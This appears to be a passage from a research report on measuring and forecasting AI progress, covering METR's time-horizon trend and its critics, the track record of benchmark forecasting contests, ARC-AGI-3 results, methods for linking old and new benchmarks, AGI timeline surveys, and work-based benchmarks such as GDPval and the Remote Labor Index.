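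METR has since tried measures that don't depend on a list of timed tasks, including the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure won't run out of tasks, but the test covered a single project, and the human cost comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

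METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

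METR updated its time horizons work on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

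### Clean tasks and messy work

The judgement tasks address a long-standing complaint about METR's original tasks, which have exact instructions and results that a program can check. Witkin calls the original tasks contrived and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. For example, they involve no other people, few limit resources, and mistakes carry little penalty.

METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work. To find out whether this distorts the trend, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel or its environment changed during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved on them at a similar rate. This supports METR's estimate of the doubling time but not its estimate of the horizon. METR's later study of SWE-bench fixes also found that automatic scoring overstates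 the models' performance, since maintainers would have merged far fewer fixes than passed the tests.

The largest body of evidence from real work comes from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses this and similar Google data to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections of METR's curve give time horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

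Much of that gap may come from whose working times are used. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's horizons use contractors' times, while OpenAI's estimates presumably assume researchers who know the company's systems. If so, adjusting for this difference shrinks the gap from a factor of 33 to a factor between 2 and 7.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates for two lengths of task gives a rough check.

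| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's line since 2023, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. On these numbers, Naam is right about work that has to be reliable, and METR's pace holds for work where a 50% success rate is enough. Two points per month are little data for fitting a curve, and the last row extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table, though the result agrees with Naam's 16 minutes.

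### Doubtful human times

In version 1.1, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a task that half the engineers fail is harder than the successful times indicate. If all the human times were off by the typical difference between two engineers, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a two-hour horizon could be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would move a forecast by only about five months. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make long tasks look shorter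 than they are and could affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

The link between human time and difficulty for AI also varies along the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. If tasks in that range are all about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, which would count as almost four doublings.

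### What a 50% success rate means

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody would call a worker who fails half the time reliable. But at its 50% horizon, a model may consistently succeed on some tasks and consistently fail on others. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks the model always completed could safely hand them over, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

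METR also publishes the 80% horizon and says a 99% version would need many more tasks, all very short. The curve from the small example above, for instance, would put the 99% horizon at about 18 seconds. At that length, a single broken task or carelessly timed human attempt could change the result.

Marcus also points out that the suite still has plenty of room to measure improvement at an 80% success rate. Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was at the limit of what METR can measure, had an 80% horizon of only about four hours. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend after a delay. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* put the delay between 50% and 80% at 14 months, or two doublings. At the faster pace since 2023, two doublings take less than nine months.

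### A levelling curve through the same scores

An exponential curve and the early part of an S-shaped one look alike, so a good fit to past scores can't settle whether growth will continue. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models:

h(d) = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of the rise. Growth in minutes per month increases up to the turning point and shrinks afterwards. METR had placed any turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one in the past, on 6 June 2025.

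Ge and colleagues' S-curve fits the scores more closely than METR's line, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured the error in raw horizon lengths, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight, because errors on horizons of a few seconds are tiny by comparison. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for a 2019 model as for a 2025 one. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers where METR's line has two, and Ge and colleagues held back no scores to test it on.

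METR replies that growth shows no sign of slowing, and that small changes in the data can greatly change the ceiling of an S-curve. For example, the turning point here is 6 June 2025, and an S-curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point. METR's scores on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, so the curve was at about 115 minutes and its ceiling was about 230 minutes, slightly under four hours.

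Ge and colleagues' list of models ends at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one model before Claude Opus 4.5, whose score was above the paper's ceiling. METR had published that score, 289 minutes, on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours and Mythos Preview about 16. The change of task suite explains little of the gap, since GPT-5's score rose by 55% under version 1.1 and a ceiling 55% higher would still be only six hours. METR's line was also too low, though by less. Extended from Opus 4.5 at a doubling time of 131 days, it gives about eight hours for Opus 4.6, which is within that model's wide interval.

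Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, in which a horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The first passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the second is projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. They proved that a product of several such curves grows roughly exponentially as long as a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off. Without another breakthrough, their forecast stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

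METR's older suite can't show whether growth in time horizons is flattening, because its scores are unreliable above 16 hours. Later evidence mostly points against a flattening. METR's November update still found exponential growth on tasks that a program can check, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours between March and October. The main evidence for a flattening is Naam's finding that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew slowly from June to October.

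Ge and colleagues presented the levelling curve as a plausible alternative, not a prediction that breakthroughs would end, and asked others to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning was likely. AI's own contribution to progress may be such an advance. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR credited AI with most of the speed-up in the company's progress by October 2026.

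## Dated forecasts of benchmark scores and how they turned out

A trend line like METR's becomes a forecast when someone uses it to predict a specific value by a specific date. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts for AI benchmarks and compared them with the results. The forecasters underestimated scores more often than they overestimated them.

### Why forecasters rely on public scores

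Forecasting contests need questions that people can settle without an argument. Benchmark scores suit them because they are free to read, numerical and dated. Anyone can look up the best published score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, on a given day, whereas the question of when AI became "good at mathematics" has no exact answer. Organisers can grade forecasts against the published scores, and forecasters can extrapolate from past ones.

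Forecasting questions about benchmark scores need careful rules about which results count. In one contest, a score on MATH counted only if the system had no calculator. The best qualifying score by the end of June 2023 was 69.6%, while a paper from that August reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that runs code.

Forecasts of measures other than benchmark scores cause more trouble. In its survey about 2025, the website AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for persuasion. OpenAI then removed that category from its safety framework, so the question had no answer. AI Digest also gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but this used OpenAI's sales from four months earlier. Epoch AI later put the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. Questions that depend on experts' opinions can also lead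 to disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, revised one of its reports after critics found an error in how it had presented such a question.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, looks like a better basis for forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the inputs with predictive value because it follows from the economics of hardware. Language models drafted most of this report for the research organisation RAND, under human direction. But companies increasingly do not disclose how much compute they use for training.

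Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to build a forecast from compute and capability data but found too few models with both. The audit covers 62 systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight) up to 12 August 2026. Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the closed systems, including all those from 2026. Every open-weight system has a compute estimate, but none has a METR time horizon. Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon, and they aren't a random sample, since companies decide what to disclose.

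Most of the measurements also come from one place. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) are from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Costa measures the concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares s of all the sources:

H = Σ sᵢ² = 0.542

The record is slightly more concentrated than one split equally between two sources (1 / 0.542 = 1.85 equal sources). A flaw in METR's tasks or human working times would therefore affect most of the evidence. But one author selected the 62 systems, mainly to compare compute with capability, and Costa lists four known models that are missing. A sample with Arena's ratings or more of Epoch AI's test runs would probably look less concentrated.

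### The first contests underestimated progress

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. They gave a probability for every possible score, so Steinhardt could check whether the results fell within the range they considered likely.

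| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold. A score above 50% came three years early, on the day of the deadline. One day earlier the best score was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% for the deadline would have been too high.

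The forecasts for 2023 were better. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of the personal forecast Steinhardt registered in July 2022, meaning Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, did about as well. The Hypermind group was roughly right on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU.

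A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
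| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 9% probability still happens about one time in eleven, so a single row is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four such results are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed on all four.

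Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about clean energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but did not clearly beat the trend rule.

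*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports a similar split in another contest. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of compute and the number of publications. Across all the questions, these errors cancelled out.

Progress on the first version of the ARC puzzles was also faster than forecasters on Metaculus expected. The median answer to *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was July 2026, and the forecasters gave only a 25% chance to a date before late June 2025. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. Only four people had made a forecast, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

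### The forecasts for 2025

In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research. Most were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the starting scores, the median forecasts and the results. Where the o3 announcement changed a starting score, the table gives the later score.

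| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench missed in opposite directions, although respondents had expected about the same progress on both, measured by the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Their forecasts implied that the odds would rise by a factor of 2.9 on SWE-bench Verified and 3.0 on Cybench. The odds actually rose by a factor of 1.7 on SWE-bench Verified and 8.5 on Cybench.

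Some forecasters said they expected developers to withhold high Cybench scores because a model that was good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Forecasters expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies put it at the top of their announcements and would concentrate on improving their results. Epoch AI found the arguments for a high SWE-bench Verified score sensible and could not fully explain why progress was slower.

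The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It forecast a best score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, as AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so the survey's 88% was reached less than four months late and the scenario's 85% less than ten months late. Both errors were smaller than the 2021 contest's error on MATH, which was three years.

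The respondents did worse on questions outside the benchmarks. They expected the three AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. Even tripling the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. The median respondent overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on such questions.

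### The forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published a new set of forecasts in January 2026. The set included the 24-hour median for METR's time horizon in December, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After giving up this forecast in March, Cotra explained how the choice of trend had shaped it. The calculation starts from a horizon of five hours at the beginning of the year:

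horizon in December = 5 hours × 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Extrapolating METR's time horizon with the doubling time of about seven months since 2019 gives 16 hours. The trend since 2024, with a doubling time under four months, gives 43 hours, and the 3.5-month doubling time of 2025 alone gives 54. Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, but later concluded that the 2025 trend would have been a better guide. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. METR's January task suite can't settle either forecast because its results are unreliable above 16 hours.

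Two forecasts from the same set have clearer results. One was that the ECI would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November. The other was that the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath would be around 80%. According to OpenAI's launch page, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the fourth and hardest tier by September.

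The January set also included ten tasks without a numerical score. AI was given about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of the other five. Cotra reviewed these forecasts in mid-August, with the help of two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), the blog where they had appeared. AI systems had beaten a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, both on the easier list. They had probably made a passable visual novel. Cotra judged that they had met the harder list's prediction about publishable mathematics "in spirit". No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, and nobody had documented one organising a child's birthday party.

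If the probabilities were right, four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should have been completed by December, so the score in August was on course or slightly ahead. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than predicted, but noted that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Deciding whether a party "counts" also took more judgement than reading a leaderboard.

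### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 was designed to be unlike the tests that models had mastered. In earlier versions, the test-taker saw a few solved puzzles and had to solve the next one. The new version consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. At its release in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the leading models scored below 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation.

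The score measures how few actions a player needs, as well as whether it finishes. Critics pointed out that the launch version compared models with the second-best human player and squared the ratio of the human's action count to the model's. A model that took 100 actions where that person had taken 10 would get (10 ÷ 100)² = 1%, even though it had solved the level. A model could therefore solve some levels and still score near zero. The organisers made the rules more generous in April, and the baseline in September was the median person who had completed the level.

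The table gives scores under two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
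| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The blogger ddxgz reported the first two scores in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The third was disputed, as The Decoder reported in August. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its own settings and announced a much better result than the official 7.8%, arguing that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model. ARC Prize argued that a shared set-up is the fair way to compare companies, but it later decided to report both results, as it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

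GPT-6 Astra's best score was 37 points higher under the adapted harness than under the standard one. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning settings under the standard harness, but were all above 96% under the adapted one. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted harness is arguably closer to the conditions human players have. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

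GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both took the test under the standard harness after the April change, and the score still rose eightfold in about a month, so neither the harness nor the rule change explains the whole rise.

Forecasts of the timing were more accurate than the early scores might suggest. In June, Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3*, a prediction market with little money in it, put the chance of this happening before January 2027 at 52% and before July 2026 at 15%. A model reached 50% in September. François Chollet, who created the ARC series, had said at the launch that a leading model would saturate the test in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. Saturation took six months on the adapted harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra was still 30 points short in November, so Chollet's forecast could still be right for that harness.

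ARC Prize was also wrong to expect AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called this a major advance but did not claim that the model was generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

### What breaks when a new test replaces an old one

Once a benchmark is saturated, forecasting its scores is no longer useful. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a ten-year forecast has to span several generations of tests. If a forecaster simply joins each new series to the old one, scores will drop at every change of test even though no model has gotten worse.

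The remedy is to find models that took both tests and use them to convert one scale into the other. Costa writes the conversion as

g(new score) = α + β · g(old score) + error

where g is the scale on which the analyst compares scores, such as the logarithm. If β is 1, the new test shifts every score by the same amount and the trend keeps its slope. If β is not 1, the new test also stretches or squeezes the trend.

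Costa compared METR's Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 using the seven systems in the audit that had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope β is 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks, which converts to 137 days on the new ones (165 ÷ 1.206). METR measured 131 days on the new tasks, so most of the apparent speed-up came from the change of test, though nobody knows which version is closer to the truth.

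The result for MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depends on the scale. Costa compared the same six models in four ways.

| Scale for the scores | Slope β |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the odds (logit) | 0.976 |
| Units of a bell curve (probit) | 1.043 |
| Plain percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

On the first two scales, MMLU-Pro is simply a harder version of MMLU. In plain percentages, the gaps between models are almost a third larger on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The first two scales suit scores that can't go below 0% or above 100%, but other choices are defensible too. MMLU-Pro also differs from MMLU in format and emphasis, so it may measure a partly different ability, and no formula can convert scores for one ability into scores for another.

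Six or seven models are also too few for a reliable test. With that many, the method has an 80% chance of detecting that a slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU pair, according to Costa. Few organisations test that many models twice, partly because developers withdraw old ones. Costa's regression treats the old scores as exact, although METR's intervals are wide.

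Forecast dates can shift when the test behind them changes. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, moved his median forecast for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The listed reasons included the switch to Time Horizon 1.1, new models and revised estimates.

### From a score to a date for human-level AI

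A forecast date like mid-2028 depends both on how scores will change and on a judgment about which score would mean the milestone has been reached. The contests have tested forecasters only on predicting scores.

Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores are weak evidence that the same forecasters are right about when human-level AI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the 2025 respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about equally well. People can expect the same scores and disagree about what those scores imply. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* who expected general AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it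 is decades away. The 2022 tournament also found no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute studied this disagreement by asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen to AI progress and society given certain hypothetical results. The experts still disagreed considerably about what such results would imply. Some thought that automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubted it.

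The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. The original model estimated the date from METR's time horizons, so it needed a current horizon, a growth rate and the horizon that would count as reaching the milestone. A simplified version starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and assumes that horizons double every 131 days.

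| Horizon that would count as an Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | June 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | September 2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | December 2029 |

The choice of threshold moves the date by two and a half years, and no data can show in advance which threshold is right. The AI Futures Project's forecasters said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also disagreed about whether the doubling time would shrink as models improved, a possibility the table doesn't account for.

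For this reason, they later preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, the waiting time is

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

In mid-2026, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that it would be 20 at the milestone, and that the doubling time was five months. That gives a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in spring 2028. The threshold is easier to interpret here, but current uplift is much harder to measure. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range from a METR study that may have been biased downwards, the wait would be 33 months. Starting from 4, as a survey of Anthropic's staff suggested, it would be 13. Unlike benchmark scores, these estimates are largely people's opinions of their own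 productivity. The forecast also assumes that AI companies advance as fast as they technically can, without a pause or new rules that slow them down.

AI Futures Project also uses its past errors to adjust its dates. When it graded *AI 2027* in early 2026, it found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence, originally set in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected compute to grow more slowly. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, and counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

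Surveys ask people for dates directly, so the assumptions behind each answer go unstated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

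Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100 moves their 50% date from 2050 to around 2057.

In the same survey's question about METR's benchmark, the median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups therefore expected AGI about 20 years after that. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 were already looking low by the time the survey closed in May. The medians for the best 80% time horizon were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, and METR had by then published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

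Forecast dates for advanced AI depend as much on how it is defined as on the evidence. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that the first date had moved 13 years closer since the previous survey a year earlier, and the second had moved 48 years closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's own AGI question will resolve only when more than half of its panellists agree that AGI exists.

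## Benchmarks built from paid work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents

Forecasters can agree on a future benchmark score and still disagree about what it would mean for people's jobs. Three recent benchmarks are meant to make scores easier to interpret by testing AI on the kind of work that clients and employers pay for. GDPval comes from OpenAI, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and APEX-Agents from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help build and test AI.

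| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | About 2 hours |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | Three human judges | An AI model with a checklist |
| Meaning of the score | Share of comparisons that the model won or tied against a professional | Share of projects done at least as well as by the freelancer | Share of attempts that met every requirement |
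| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) |
| Later best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |

### GDPval: better or worse than a professional's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations with high total pay and mostly computer-based work, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work.

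In one task, the model plays an account manager at a maker of medical equipment and prepares a price quote for a possible customer. It gets the customer's request and a price list, has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and delivers a spreadsheet. Experts in the same occupation then spend more than an hour comparing its file with a professional's, without being told which is which.

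A model doesn't need 100% to match the professionals. Two equally good professionals would win equally often against each other, and a tie counts as a success for both, so each would score

(100% + share of ties) ÷ 2

In February 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 71%, including 21 points from ties. With that many ties, equal performance would have scored about 60%, so the graders already preferred its work on average.

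Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what a score is worth in working time. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the model's working time, R the time for checking, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert needs alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, or about 4.5 minutes per task, and had a win rate of 39%. That gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have cost the expert time. The break-even point is a win rate of about 28%. At 74%, and with the same times for working and checking, the task would take about 220 minutes.

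This is a calculation, not a measurement of anyone at work, and it leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes. Other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing answers and considered about 3% catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, and about 26% too bad to use. If the 3% share holds for all its losses, roughly one GPT-5 deliverable in 55 would have done serious harm. About half of the losing answers were acceptable but weaker than the professional's, so the win rate understates how often the work was usable.

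### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from finished projects they bought from freelancers, mostly on the hiring site Upwork. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained, with a brief, a price and a finished product. The original clients had paid an average of about $600 per project.

In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut centre stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The freelancer delivered a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. The AI being tested gets the same brief, a reference photo and a table of measurements. Three judges compare its files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work.

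At launch the best system, the agent product Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). The successes were mainly sound editing, logos, reports and simple data graphics. Many failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of this sixfold rise comes from a better set-up. The first models had an hour and $30 per project. The newer ones get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it improves. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same kind of set-up, so Fable 5's lead over it is better evidence of progress between models. That comparison still isn't quite equal, because Fable 5 had $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50.

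If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted result would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The actual cost is lower because most projects finish under the limit, but the client would also have to pick out the good results.

### APEX-Agents: a checklist in a simulated office

For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out client projects for five to ten days. Each of the 33 projects produced a simulated office with email, chat and spreadsheet programs and an average of 166 files. Experts then wrote tasks that an agent can solve only by working through this material.

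In one short example, the agent has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places. It takes the share price from a valuation spreadsheet and divides it by the earnings per share, which it has to find in the right set of annual accounts. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, checks the answer against a list of one to ten requirements, and the agent fails the task if the answer misses any of them.

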